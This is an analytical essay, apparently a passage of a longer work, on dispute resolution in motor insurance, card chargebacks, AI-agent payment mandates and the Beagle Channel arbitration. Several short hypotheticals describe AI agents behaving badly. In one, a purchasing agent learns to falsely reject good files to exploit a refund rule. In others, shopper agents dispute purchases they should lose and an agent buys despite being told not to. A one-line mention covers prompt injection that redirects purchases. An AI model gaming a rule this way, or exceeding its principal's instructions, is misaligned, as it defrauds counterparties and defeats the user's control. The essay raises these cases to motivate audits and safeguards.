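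Insurers with mostly comprehensive customers had long said that knock-for-knock kept premiums down. Richardson writes that once they left the agreement, they were often surprised to recover most of what they paid out at no appreciable cost. He gives no figures for this, but prices moved as the example would predict. Third-party premiums went from about half the comprehensive rate to around 75% of it, as much from a fall in comprehensive premiums as from a rise in third-party ones. Insurers that had specialised in third-party cover then started looking for comprehensive customers.

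Recovering money wasn't always so easy later on. According to the CII Claims Faculty's figures, by 2012 about 20% of damage claims needed lawyers, which doubled the cost of an average £1,250 claim. Averaged over all claims, this added £250 each, still far less than the £1,250 at stake, so an insurer in A's position would have been right to leave. But claims were most often settled after 600 to 700 days, and small claims took as long as large ones.

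By then the original mismatch had mostly gone. Comprehensive policies brought in over 90% of private motor premiums in 2011, according to the Competition Commission's working paper *Background to private motor insurance* (2013). Even so, the CII Claims Faculty rejected a return to knock-for-knock because insurers' customers still differed too much.

### From a formula to trust and audits

After knock-for-knock ended, insurers went back to claiming from whoever was at fault. They could resolve disputes under a memorandum of understanding, as Insurance Times' *New rules in motor claims* reported. If an insurer accepted liability for a repair bill under the memorandum, this did not affect either driver's claim for uninsured losses. The Association of British Insurers, the industry's trade body, drew up other memoranda on matters such as courtesy cars.

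Many insurers also signed two-party deals, known as RIPE agreements, to cut paperwork. The insurer claiming the money states what it paid, and the other normally accepts the figure without seeing the bills. Several prominent deals failed in mid-2011 after what the CII Claims Faculty calls a "high profile breakdown of trust".

RIPE agreements were nonetheless common when Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined them for its *Private motor insurance market investigation* (2014). Under the version it describes, another participant audits 50 of each insurer's claims every six months. If an insurer fails the audit, its partners can demand another audit or full documents for a period. Any participant can suspend or cancel a deal at any time, and the deals are not legally enforceable.

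An audit of 50 claims is quite a strong check on routine padding. If an insurer pads 5% of its claims and the auditor recognises padded bills, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If it pads only 1%, the chance is 39%. But the audit can't settle what an insurer is entitled to charge, which became the bigger dispute.

RSA, a large insurer, repaired customers' cars through its own repair company and billed the at-fault driver's insurer more than the work had cost. A county court ruled against the practice in 2011. Two rivals, Allianz and Provident, then challenged RSA in the High Court and lost. The judge held that the reasonable cost of a repair was what a consumer would pay on the open market, which might be more than an insurer with bulk discounts had paid. In Insurance Times' *Insurer hails clarification of law in paving way to reaching bilaterals*, Allianz's head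 of technical claims estimated that the practice would add about 25% to repair bills and expected other insurers to feel forced to copy it. RSA put the average increase in the mid-teens.

If every insurer adds 25% to its bills, those that claim as much as they pay gain nothing and have more bills to dispute. Each still has a reason to add the 25% as long as the others do. Two insurers can avoid this by promising each other lower bills, and RSA's chief executive said the ruling would make such deals easier to reach.

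### Why the two-party deals stayed rare

RSA signed an agreement with The Co-operative Insurance in July 2012. Both insurers would appoint staff to oversee claims between them and follow an escalation plan before either sued, Insurance Journal (2012) reported. RSA hoped it would be the first of a series. The Co-operative continued to object after signing, and later criticised RSA's billing model to the Competition Commission, according to Mitchell, in *CIS calls for Competition Commission action on subrogated claims model*.

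The commission had begun investigating car insurance in September 2012, and the Competition and Markets Authority took over in April 2014. One concern was that the company arranging a blameless driver's repair or hire car doesn't have to pay for it. The stronger two-party deals tried to address this by limiting what each insurer could claim. For hire cars, the blameless driver's insurer agreed to rent directly at set rates instead of passing the customer to a credit hire company, which lends a car and bills the other side. For repairs, it agreed to pass on its discounts and rebates.

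These deals covered only about 5% of replacement cars and 3.5% of repairs for blameless drivers. Insurers told the Competition and Markets Authority that the deals were hard to administer, and that differences between companies, such as size and how much they sold through brokers, made it hard to agree terms. They also worried about competition law, which bars them from discussing future prices in such talks. The regulator saw no evidence that the deals broke the law.

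The ten largest insurers would also have needed 45 separate deals to cover every pair among them. They held 64% of the market, so if collisions happened at random, both drivers would have been customers of these ten only about 41% of the time.

The Competition and Markets Authority imposed no remedy for the problem of one party arranging services and another paying for them, which added only about £3 a year to the average premium. Instead, it encouraged companies to consider using two-party deals more widely, according to *CMA finalises changes for car insurance*.

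Insurers got further with the credit hire companies, although the hire company always claims and the insurer always pays. After repeated lawsuits over charges, the two sides launched the General Terms of Agreement in 1999. A committee with equal numbers from each side and an independent chairman sets maximum daily rates. The agreement is voluntary, but most large insurers and hire companies subscribe. *Background to credit hire companies* (2014), an appendix to the regulator's report, suggests that hire companies join because, although they can usually charge more outside the agreement, they run a higher risk of being paid late, in part or not at all. A data seller and its customers might accept common terms for the same reason.

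In some deals with hire companies, an insurer might accept higher hire charges when its own driver was at fault in return for larger referral fees when it sent the hire company a driver who was not at fault. Referral fees to insurers averaged £339 in 2012. Both companies could profit from such a deal while motorists paid for it through their premiums.

The CII Claims Faculty wanted something closer to arbitration for damage claims of up to £10,000. Its proposed protocol gave insurers fixed periods to respond, exchange evidence and negotiate. If they still disagreed, an adjudicator would choose one side's position, and the whole process would take at most 72 days. The group expected this all-or-nothing choice to encourage settlement, but in bargaining experiments by Farber and his colleagues, a similar rule produced at least as many disputes as ordinary arbitration.

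Each side would pay £575 plus tax. The group estimated that this would save the industry £216 million a year, partly by halving the number of disputes that needed a decision. But it counted only one side's fee. With both fees included, the saving would be about £151 million, or about £22 million if the number of disputes didn't fall.

The group also thought insurers were unlikely to accept legally binding decisions, because a finding of fault could affect later injury claims from the same accident. American insurers avoid that problem by agreeing that an arbitrator's finding has almost no effect outside the case.

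### How quickly an AI agent could find the gap

The knock-for-knock formula ignored fault, so insurers could profit by changing which accidents they brought to it. The insurers that lost out eventually cancelled, so the agreement ended without anyone having to defy a ruling. An arbitrator who assigned fault would have removed that particular way to profit, but insurers would have had to pay for each case.

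An insurer changes its mix of customers one policy at a time, so even a shrewd underwriter needed years to exploit the agreement fully. An AI agent that places many small orders might need only days. Suppose the two software companies from the opening example agree that a buyer pays half price for any file it rejects. The buyer's agent orders 200 files a day at $100 each. All of them are good, but it rejects two by mistake. The buyer pays $50 each for those two and keeps the data. If the buyer adjusts its agent to reduce spending, the agent could learn to reject more files without anyone telling it to cheat.

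If the agent started rejecting every file, the seller would lose another $9,900 a day. The seller's own software would probably detect the change at once, but if the contract requires 60 days' notice to leave, as the American insurers' agreement does, the seller would lose $594,000 before it could get out. An agent that rejected only 10% of the files would cost the seller $54,000 over the same period, and the change would be easier to mistake for a bad batch.

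These speeds are guesses, and a seller could protect itself with a shorter notice period or a cap on rejections. It could also borrow the audit from the RIPE agreements. The companies would use the formula for ordinary rejections, but an arbitrator would inspect 50 randomly chosen rejected files whenever the rejection rate jumped. In this example, the arbitrator would find that all 50 were good.

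## How card networks charge banks for escalating a dispute

A bank that joins Visa or Mastercard agrees in advance to how the network will decide its payment disputes with any other member bank. Visa publishes its rules, including those for disputes and arbitration. American insurers make a similar agreement when they join Arbitration Forums, but in a card dispute the network itself is the arbitrator, and the loser pays it a fee of several hundred dollars.

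A card purchase usually involves two banks, the issuer, which gave the shopper the card, and the acquirer, which collects payments for the merchant. The shopper and the merchant are not members of the network, so each depends on its own bank to argue its side. Visa (2026) counted 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019 and about a hundred times as many as the insurers file with Arbitration Forums. No network could hold that many hearings, so nearly all disputes have to end without one.

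### From chargeback to ruling

Suppose a shopper pays $100 by Visa for a headset that turns out to be faulty, and the merchant refuses a refund. She normally has 120 days to complain to the bank that issued her card (the issuer), though the limit is up to 540 days for some late deliveries, according to Chargeflow, which sells dispute-handling software. In a chargeback, the issuer refunds her and takes the $100 back from the merchant's bank (the acquirer), which takes it from the merchant.

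The acquirer has 30 days to respond with the merchant's evidence, though the merchant's payment company often sets an earlier deadline. In the United States, Visa charges $1.05 for a response within ten days and more for a later one, according to *Visa Rule Changes*, a guide from Chargebacks911, another company in the same business. An issuer that isn't persuaded by the evidence can start pre-arbitration, a final exchange in which one side concedes or the case moves towards a ruling. Each response stage lasts up to 30 days, and a bank then has ten days to file for arbitration. Visa decides the case and charges the loser $600, up from $500 before April 2025. If the shopper complains on the last day allowed, the ruling could come more than six months after the purchase.

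Visa handles fraud claims a little differently. Its software assigns liability at the start, and the acquirer has to begin pre-arbitration if it disagrees.

Under Mastercard's rules, the issuer has 45 days from the merchant's response to start pre-arbitration, according to Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Chargeback Process*. The merchant can then pay the disputed amount plus a fee, or refuse. If it refuses, the issuer has ten days to give up or file for arbitration, where the loser pays $500.

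ServiceNow's *About pre-arbitration and arbitration* explains that either bank can appeal a Visa ruling, but only to Visa. A bank has little reason to defy a ruling, because banks settle their card payments through the network, which can deduct what the loser owes from what it is due. A bank that lost its membership would also lose its Visa business, which is worth far more than a disputed purchase such as a headset. Visa has little to gain from favouring one bank in a single case, but it wants shoppers to feel safe using cards, which may influence the rules it writes.

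### When escalating is worth the fee

Let V be the amount in dispute, F the fee the loser pays, and p the chance that a bank wins if it escalates. A bank that gives up gets nothing. If it escalates, it gains V when it wins and pays F when it loses, so its average gain is

pV − (1 − p)F

This is more than zero only if

p > F/(V + F)

With a $500 fee and a $100 claim, a bank gains on average from escalating only if its chance of winning is above 500/600, or 83%. The same threshold applies to the opposing bank, which saves $100 if it fights and wins, but pays the $500 fee on top of the $100 if it loses.

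| Amount in dispute | Chance needed with Mastercard's $500 fee | Chance needed with Visa's $600 fee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $30 | 94% | 95% |
| $100 | 83% | 86% |
| $500 | 50% | 55% |
| $1,000 | 33% | 38% |
| $10,000 | 5% | 6% |

The fee works well to deter weak claims for small sums, but it also deters strong ones. Suppose an issuer has an 80% chance of winning a $100 claim under Mastercard's rules. Escalating would bring in $80 on average and cost $100 in fees, so the issuer should drop the claim. A merchant that understands this can refuse to pay at pre-arbitration, wait for the issuer to give up, and keep the $100 despite having a bad case.

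A large issuer might escalate anyway to build a reputation for always filing such claims. If merchants believed it would, refusing to pay would cost them 0.8 × $600 = $480 on average, while conceding would cost $100 plus a smaller fee. Most would concede, so the issuer would seldom have to pay for a ruling. A small bank with a handful of disputes a year couldn't recover the cost of building that reputation.

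The fee deters almost nobody from escalating a large claim. If the purchasing agent in the road-closure dispute had paid its $10,000 by Visa card, either side could reasonably demand a ruling even if it had only a 6% chance of winning. A fee that rises with the claim would avoid this. If the loser paid half the amount in dispute, a side would need a one-in-three chance of winning to justify escalating a claim of any size. But a fee of $15 on a $30 claim wouldn't cover the cost of deciding it, so someone else would have to pay the difference.

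The formula leaves out the cost of preparing a case. Chargeflow advises merchants to count staff time and any handling fees before they escalate, and to ignore money they have already spent. If preparation costs c whatever the result, the threshold rises to (F + c)/(V + F). For a $100 claim with a $500 fee, spending $50 on preparation raises the threshold from 83% to 92%. If preparation costs $100, even a certain win would only break even. Some merchants can't escalate at all because they use Stripe, a payment company that does not support arbitration.

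Arbitration Forums charges a $50 filing fee. Ignoring staff time, an insurer with a $100 claim needs only a 50% chance of winning to justify filing, but an insurer that is certain to win would still spend half the claim on the fee. The card networks' fee costs a certain winner nothing, so it suits parties with strong evidence and discourages those with honest but uncertain claims.

### Cheap disputes at the start

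A $600 fee at the last stage doesn't stop people from opening disputes, since a shopper usually pays nothing to complain. Visa tries to limit disputes by charging the banks that issue its cards. In the United States, a bank pays $5 for each dispute above certain thresholds if its ratio of disputes to sales is more than 150% of the regional average, according to Chargebacks911's *Visa Chargeback Rules*.

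AI agents could strain this arrangement. Suppose a shopper's agent disputes every $30 purchase she dislikes. If a response costs the merchant $20 in staff time and works half the time, it recovers only $15 on average, so the merchant is better off not responding. The agent then wins every dispute, including the ones it deserves to lose. Visa's $5 charge might restrain the first bank whose customers used such agents. But if every bank's customers used them, the average would rise too, and no bank would be far enough above it to be charged.

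Cheaper responses would help. Visa now offers acquirers an AI tool that fills in response questionnaires for their merchants. If the tool cut the cost of a response to $5, the merchant in this example would gain $10 on average by contesting each dispute, and filing bad disputes would be less reliably profitable.

### What a signed mandate records

Evidence is also harder to assess when an AI agent makes the purchase. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has an order from the right account, the AI company has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The retailer may have relied on a general permission the shopper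 gave the agent weeks earlier.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a principal has authorised its agent to do. An Intent Mandate sets out the conditions for a purchase, such as a blue shirt for under $30. A Cart Mandate covers the actual basket, including the particular shirt and its price. The signatures tie the purchase to the shopper's stated conditions, according to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article by the law firm FBT Gibbons. They also protect against prompt injection, in which someone plants text that changes what the agent tries to buy.

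Whoever decides a dispute can check who signed a mandate, whether its text has changed since, and whether the basket meets its conditions. In Fortune's example, there would be no mandate to buy anything, so the shopper should win. Mandates can also protect merchants. Suresh, of the payment company Worldpay, writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that shoppers may falsely blame a rogue agent for purchases they regret. Without a signed record, she expects the outcome of such disputes to be close to chance, with issuers inclined to believe the cardholder.

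But a mandate can't show that the agent bought what its principal wanted. The law firm Goodwin describes an agent that books a flight within every limit the traveller set, but with a one-hour connection in which she must clear customs and recheck her bags. Every signature could be valid and the ticket would still be useless, because no one had specified that the connection must be possible. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) attributes the problem to the fact that nobody can specify every contingency in advance.

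The agent can also make mistakes when it turns the shopper's spoken request into written conditions. Showing her those conditions before the search starts would catch some of these mistakes, but she is unlikely to notice a missing condition. Asking her to approve the final basket and the merchant's terms would catch more, but she would then have to do much of the work she wanted the agent to do.

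A narrow mandate leaves less room for argument than a broad one. If a shopper names the item, the seller, the price and the date, an arbitrator can check each against the order, but if she asks for "something good", there is almost nothing to check. The two software companies would have the same trouble with their road-closure file. A mandate to buy closures for one region for up to $10,000 would cover data from either the past day or the past week, so the companies would still need acceptance criteria.

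### Who bears the loss when an agent buys badly

Visa added rules for agent purchases in April 2026. According to Goodwin, a company that lets shoppers buy through AI agents must register with Visa, verify the shopper's instructions, enforce spending controls that match them, and keep records. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter article, quotes a clause that makes cardholders responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". It also reports that the rules require order confirmations to be kept for 120 days. The normal period for opening a dispute is at least as long, so a confirmation could be deleted before the merchant needs it as evidence.

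These rules control who may take part and what participants must record, but don't create a new kind of dispute. TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* reports that claims of unauthorised agent purchases on Visa cards still go through the existing category for purchases made without the card present. Mastercard's public chargeback guide of May 2026 has no category for agents' mistakes either. Mastercard deals with agents mainly through separate programmes such as Agent Pay, and FBT Gibbons found no mention of them in Mastercard's public transaction rules. Visa is developing dispute rules for agents, according to PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf*.

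Suresh writes that the issuer generally carries the fraud risk if the agent has identified itself properly and the network has issued a valid payment token. But nobody has settled who should pay when a genuine agent misunderstands its instructions.

American law treats debit and credit cards differently. A shopper who gives an agent her debit card details has probably authorised whatever it buys. In an example from FBT Gibbons, an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price, and the shopper would probably have to pay for it. With a credit card, she can dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. This right comes from federal law, so Visa's clause about responsibility shouldn't remove it. The right also gives a shopper who only dislikes the agent's choice a reason to describe the problem as a failed delivery.

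The issuer then refunds her, and the merchant usually bears the loss even if it sent exactly what the agent ordered. A merchant can resist a claim of unauthorised payment by proving that the cardholder authorised it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *The Next AI Frontier*, 2025). Such proof is less useful against a complaint about the goods. A merchant that loses too many disputes may also face penalties or lose its payment processor, so it has some reason to give refunds it doesn't owe.

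A chargeback moves money only between the two banks and their customers, even if the company that runs the AI agent caused the mistake. The shopper could sue that company for exceeding her instructions, but a lawsuit would hardly be worthwhile over a $30 shirt. Large merchants can make AI companies accept some of the risk by contract, but small merchants usually lack the bargaining power. At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reported.

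American Express has promised to protect cardholders when registered agents buy for them. According to Suresh, this leaves open how much of the loss the merchant must absorb. JPMorgan Chase is more cautious and blocks agents that try to shop with a customer's card number, as PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reported in November. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup.

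An agent can also pay without a card. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets software pay a website immediately in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. FBT Gibbons notes that x402 has no chargebacks, so a buyer has no standard way to reverse a payment. If the purchasing agent had paid for the road-closure file this way, the seller would already have its $10,000, and the buyer would have to bring the claim. Without an arbitration agreement or an escrow, the buyer's main choices would be to sue or write off the money.

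## The Beagle Channel award that Argentina refused

In 1977 a court of arbitration awarded three small islands near Cape Horn to Chile. Argentina had promised to accept the result, but it declared the award void, and by December 1978 the two countries were close to war. Nobody could enforce the award against Argentina the way Visa can enforce a ruling against a bank that loses a dispute under its rules, by deducting the money from what the bank is due.

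### A treaty that had already worked once

Argentina and Chile signed a standing arbitration agreement, the General Treaty of Arbitration, in May 1902, and Britain agreed to be the permanent arbitrator. In the 1960s the two countries used the treaty to settle stretches of their land frontier. The United Nations' *Argentine-Chile Frontier Case* (1966) contains the award that Queen Elizabeth II, the formal arbitrator, gave in December 1966. A year later Chile's ambassador in London wrote that both countries had fully carried it out, in a letter included in the United Nations' *Dispute between Argentina and Chile concerning the Beagle Channel* (1977), a collection of documents from the later case.

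The ambassador was asking Britain to arbitrate again, this time over Picton, Nueva and Lennox, three islands at the eastern end of the Beagle Channel. Argentina and Chile had tried and failed to arrange a legal ruling on them in 1915, 1938 and 1960. Argentina replied that the countries had never agreed that the 1902 treaty covered this dispute. The two governments took until July 1971 to sign a submission, the document that sets out what arbitrators must decide.

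The submission named five judges of the International Court of Justice, from the United States, Britain, France, Nigeria and Sweden. They had to apply international law and could rule only on a hammer-shaped area marked on the map. Britain could ratify or reject their decision but not change it.

Chile and Argentina disagreed about how to read their 1881 boundary treaty, which came without a map. It gave Chile all the islands south of the Beagle Channel down to Cape Horn, and gave Argentina the islands in the Atlantic east of Tierra del Fuego. Chile said the channel ran east, passing north of all three islands, which would make them Chilean. Argentina said it turned south and passed between Picton and the much larger island of Navarino, which would leave Chile with none of the three.

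A compromise was possible in principle. In 1918 the geographer Thomas Holdich, who had sailed through the channel, advised the British government to give Picton and Lennox to Chile and Nueva to Argentina, because he thought it unwise to let Chile control the entrance. The Royal Navy's hydrographer objected that naval strategy couldn't change the meaning of a treaty. The judges of the 1970s also had to follow the treaty's meaning, regardless of naval strategy.

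### The ruling and the refusal

The case took more than five years. The judges toured the islands on a Chilean naval ship and then an Argentine one, and held hearings in Geneva in the autumn of 1976. In February 1977 the court, by then reduced to four members, unanimously awarded all three islands to Chile. It relied mainly on the text of the 1881 treaty. It also found support in the fact that Chile had openly exercised authority over the islands while Argentina repeatedly failed to react. The French judge, André Gros, thought this conduct was irrelevant but reached the same result from the negotiations that led to the treaty.

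The Queen ratified the decision in April 1977. Both governments received the award on 2 May and had nine months to carry it out. On 25 January 1978, eight days before the deadline, Argentina declared it null and void.

Argentina's declaration, reprinted with Chile's reply in *Declaración de Nulidad Argentina al Laudo de su Majestad Británica de 1977* (2010), gave six grounds:

- The court had misstated Argentina's arguments, above all about where the channel ended.
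- It had commented on disputes outside its area, including islands further south and the Strait of Magellan.
- It had contradicted itself, for example by dividing the small islands inside the channel between the countries while treating the three large ones differently.
- Its reading left parts of the 1881 treaty without any effect.
- It had made errors of geography and history.
- It had weighed the evidence in Chile's favour.

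The complaint about misstated arguments looks weak. Argentina objected that the court had described its version of the channel as reaching the sea between Lennox and Navarino, when Argentina had said the channel ended north of Lennox. But Argentina had asked in its formal submission for a boundary that followed the channel past Picton and then reached the sea between Lennox and Navarino. The two sides' wording differed only on what to call the last stretch of water.

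The complaint about jurisdiction was more serious, since an arbitrator has only the authority the parties grant. The court's reasoning touched on the southern islands, and Chile might have used those passages in a later dispute. However, the binding part of the decision applied only inside the agreed area.

Chile replied the next day that it had complied fully and that talks could never reopen what the award had settled. It was willing to negotiate the sea boundaries further out. If those talks failed, it wanted to go to the International Court of Justice under a treaty that Argentina had proposed and both countries had signed in 1972.

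In February 1978 the two military presidents, Jorge Videla and Augusto Pinochet, agreed on three rounds of negotiation, with each side keeping its position on the award. The talks failed, and on 22 December Argentina's junta began an operation to seize the islands.

### Why the promise failed

An insurer obeys an award when the gain from refusing is smaller than the value of staying in the scheme. For Argentina that value was probably low, because the treaty produced so few cases. The 1966 and 1977 awards came about ten years apart. With the discount factor of 0.9 a year from the insurers' example, a saving ten years away is worth 35% as much as the same saving today. If a dispute arose every ten years for ever, all the future savings together would be worth only about 54% of the saving from a single dispute:

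0.9¹⁰ / (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.54

For an insurer with one dispute a year, the same calculation gave nine times the saving. Argentina therefore had much less to lose from the arrangement ending, relative to the size of a typical case. It may also have cared about its reputation with other governments, which the calculation leaves out.

Argentina had to weigh this against the islands, the sea around them, and whatever Chile might later claim further south. Chile already governed the islands, so refusing the award didn't give Argentina control of them, but it preserved Argentina's claim and the chance of getting something by bargaining or by force. This was a commitment problem in Fearon's sense. Both countries had reason to promise obedience while each could hope to win, but keeping the promise was no longer in Argentina's interest once it had lost.

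The court told both countries to report the steps they were taking to carry out the award and stayed in existence until it was satisfied that they had complied, but it couldn't punish either of them for refusing. A third country might have put pressure on Argentina, but none had promised to. American insurers limit this problem by sending only claims of up to $100,000 to compulsory arbitration. Such a cap is hard to apply to a boundary, whose value depends on fishing, shipping and national pride.

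Argentina may instead have sincerely believed that the judges had broken the rules. If so, a natural remedy would have been to ask another court whether the award was valid, but Argentina asked for direct negotiations. It had some reason to avoid the International Court of Justice, because the judges who had just ruled against it came from there. Chile had offered to go to that court only over sea boundaries that the award hadn't settled. Argentina probably believed its legal objections in part and used them in part to justify refusing the award. Either way, the country that had lost was also judging whether the award was valid.

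### Why mediation succeeded

Pope John Paul II had written to both presidents on 11 December 1978. His envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samoré, started talks with both governments on 26 December. On 8 January 1979, in Montevideo, the two foreign ministers asked the Vatican to mediate. They also promised not to use force and to return gradually to the military situation of early 1977.

The Pope proposed settlement terms in December 1980, but Argentina and Chile didn't sign a treaty until November 1984. Chile kept the islands. The treaty's main articles never mention the 1977 award, but they draw a new sea boundary that begins at the end of the "existing boundary" in the channel. That point lies on the eastern edge of the area the arbitrators had ruled on, so the two governments seem to have accepted the arbitrators' line without saying so.

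Argentina gained at sea. The treaty gave it the economic zone east of the new line and agreed routes for its ships through Chilean waters. Between Cape Horn and Isla de los Estados, each country limited the territorial sea it could claim against the other to three miles. The two countries also settled the boundary at the eastern end of the Strait of Magellan and set up a commission on transport, trade and natural resources.

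The Pope may have succeeded because he could propose a broader deal than the judges could. They had to interpret an 1881 text, whereas he could offer one country islands and the other water. He told the foreign ministers in 1980 that he had combined legal justice with fairness, and that wider cooperation would make the dispute matter less. This explains the terms of the deal well, but it is a weaker explanation of why the two governments agreed, because they had been free to discuss the same subjects in 1978 and had failed to reach an agreement.

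Another explanation is the Pope's standing in two mostly Catholic countries. A general who couldn't back down to a rival might be able to make a concession to the Pope. John Paul II made this easier by saying publicly that nobody could reproach the negotiators for neglecting their national interests, even if they changed their positions. His standing may explain why the two sides stepped back in the winter of 1978–79, although the prospect of war would also have given them a reason to. It doesn't explain why they took almost four more years to settle after he proposed terms.

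Events in Argentina seem to explain the delay better. The military government lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, and an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, replaced it in December 1983. Within two months, Argentina and Chile issued a joint declaration promising a settlement as soon as possible. The new civilian government had less reason to defend the junta's refusal, and another war would have looked less attractive after the recent defeat.

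These explanations can all be partly right. The Pope's intervention probably helped to prevent a war, and the change of government probably made the final deal possible. But the mediated settlement kept the award's decision on the islands, so it would be misleading to say that mediation simply worked where arbitration had failed.

The 1984 treaty kept arbitration as a last resort. In a future dispute, the two countries first negotiate. If that fails and they can't agree on another method, a three-member commission has six months to suggest terms, which neither country has to accept. After that, either country can take the case to a five-member tribunal. If one of them refuses to appoint its arbitrator, the Swiss government can do so. The loser can ask the tribunal to revise a decision based on a forged document or a factual error, so the tribunal could consider complaints like some of Argentina's.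 But the treaty leaves compliance to "the honour of the nations".

### How often states obey

Between 1966 and 1977 the 1902 treaty produced one award that both countries obeyed and one that Argentina refused. Two cases are too few to show how risky such treaties are in general. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) cites a count by Huth and Allee of more than 30 territorial disputes that states have taken to international adjudication since the First World War. The paper doesn't report how many of the losers complied, but fewer than four cases a decade worldwide suggests that states seldom take the risk.

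A compliance rate could also mislead, because states choose which disputes to submit. Suppose that losers obey nine in ten awards in minor disputes but only three in ten in major ones, and that 27 of 30 submitted disputes are minor. The overall rate would be 84%. A government considering arbitration over something as valuable as the Beagle islands might find that figure reassuring, but if its opponent lost, the chance of compliance would be only 30%.

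Mediation is more common than arbitration. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) cites data showing that third parties mediated 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46% of those from 1990 onwards. These figures include mediation attempts that failed.

### When a mediator can do as well as an arbitrator

Hörner and his co-authors ask how much is lost when a third party can't enforce its decisions. In their model, two states dispute something that a war would partly destroy. Each state is either strong or weak, and knows only its own strength.

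Suppose the disputed territory is worth $100 and a war would destroy $20 of that. Each state has a 60% chance of being strong. If two states of equal strength fight, each can expect $40. If a strong state fights a weak one, the strong state can expect $70 and the weak one $10. A strong state that doesn't know its rival's strength therefore expects 0.4 × $70 + 0.6 × $40 = $52 from war, so it would turn down an equal split.

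Now suppose both states can accept binding arbitration. The arbitrator privately asks each state how strong it is. If both say weak, each gets $50. If only one says strong, it gets $63.33 and the other gets $36.67. If both say strong, the arbitrator imposes an equal split 44% of the time and otherwise gives up, and they fight. The risk of war stops weak states from pretending to be strong. War breaks out in 20% of disputes, the lowest rate any arbitrator can achieve in this example.

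Without enforcement, the $63.33 award would fail. The strong state would learn from it that its rival was weak, and could then expect $70 from fighting. Like Argentina, it would have a reason to refuse once it knew the ruling.

A mediator can avoid this by varying the offer. When a strong state faces a weak one, the mediator proposes $70 for the strong state two times in three and $50 otherwise. The average is still $63.33. The strong state has no reason to refuse $70. When it is offered $50, it can't tell whom it is facing, because the mediator also proposes an equal split to some pairs of strong states. There is a one-in-three chance that its rival is weak, so fighting is worth

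1/3 × $70 + 2/3 × $40 = $50

The strong state therefore gains nothing by refusing. War again breaks out in 20% of disputes, as often as under an arbitrator who can enforce the result. Hörner and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal throughout their model.

The mediator has to keep what it hears confidential. If the states announced their strength to each other, a strong state would hold out for $70 whenever its rival was weak. Weak states would then be more tempted to bluff, and only a higher risk of war between apparently strong states would deter them. With a single round of open and honest announcements, the chance of war in this example is at least 30%.

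The mediator must also be willing to walk away. Here it abandons 56% of the cases in which both states say they are strong, even though both would prefer an equal split to a war. If it always kept trying for peace, states could bluff safely, and according to Hörner and colleagues, mediation might do no better than direct talks. They also assume that the mediator is neutral, has no information of its own and can't offer money. In the data they cite, less than a third of the mediators were single states, which often have interests and money of their own.

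The Pope's mediation matches this model only in part. His envoy dealt with each government in its own capital, but in 1980 the Pope promised to continue until there was a final agreement, rather than threatening to leave. In the model, wars also come from uncertainty about strength, while Argentina's refusal was a response to a ruling that both sides understood. The model's arbitrator may choose whatever division best prevents a war, but the judges of 1977 had to interpret a treaty. The model's result therefore doesn't show that a mediator can replace a court that must decide who is right.

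Companies could meet the condition about walking away more easily than governments could. The two software companies in the road-closure dispute could agree in advance that if the mediator stops, the case goes straight to court. The mediator would then need less nerve to stop, because stopping would lead to a lawsuit rather than a war.

### How peace talks can encourage arming

Hörner and colleagues treat each state's strength as fixed. Meirowitz, Morelli and their co-authors add an earlier stage, in which each state secretly decides whether to pay for arms. If a procedure makes war less likely, it also makes arming less dangerous, so states may arm more.

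Suppose two states dispute the same $100 territory, and that arming costs $14 and turns a weak state into a strong one. Without talks, each state makes a demand, and they fight if the demands add up to more than $100. An armed state demands $70 and an unarmed one $30, so only two armed states fight. If both are unarmed, they share what is left over and get $50 each. When each state has a 60% chance of arming, an armed state expects $52 and an unarmed one $38. The $14 difference equals the cost of arms, so neither choice is better. Both states arm, and therefore fight, 36% of the time.

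If open talks let one in sixteen pairs of armed states settle on an equal split, and states armed as often as before, the chance of war would fall to 34%. But the talks would make arming slightly safer, so states would arm more often, until an armed state again faced a 60% risk of war. This happens when each state has a 64% chance of arming. The overall chance of war would then be 0.64 × 0.60 = 38%, higher than without the talks, and the states would also have spent more on arms.

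A confidential mediator has the opposite effect. It sometimes persuades a strong state to accept $50 from a weak one, so a weak state can expect more. If 60% of states armed, an unarmed state would expect $42 instead of $38, while an armed one would still expect $52. Arms that cost $14 would bring in only $10, so fewer states would buy them.

| | War if 60% of states arm | States that arm once they foresee the procedure | War after that change |
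| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No talks | 36% | 60% | 36% |
| Open talks | 34% | 64% | 38% |
| Confidential mediator | 20% | 53% | 25% |

The mediator in the model tries only to settle the dispute in front of it, but this also reduces the incentive to arm. Meirowitz and colleagues show that no other procedure reduces that incentive more, as long as the third party has no money to hand out and no information of its own.

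The warning about open talks depends on fairly narrow conditions. The states must be arming in secret, since visible weapons can deter an attack. The main proof also covers only a middle range of arming costs, which in this example is $13.33 to $15. No one has shown that the effect occurred between Argentina and Chile, although their Montevideo agreement did require both sides to return to earlier force levels.

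Companies prepare for disputes too, for instance by hiring litigators or collecting evidence against a rival. If the two software companies know that friendly talks will usually keep them out of court, each can afford a more aggressive legal team because it is less likely to have to pay for a trial. Some of that spending would be harmless, since better records help an arbitrator find out what happened. But spending to look stronger than the facts justify would only make the next dispute harder to settle.

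## Arbitrators with a stake in the result: Croatia and Slovenia, and Polymarket

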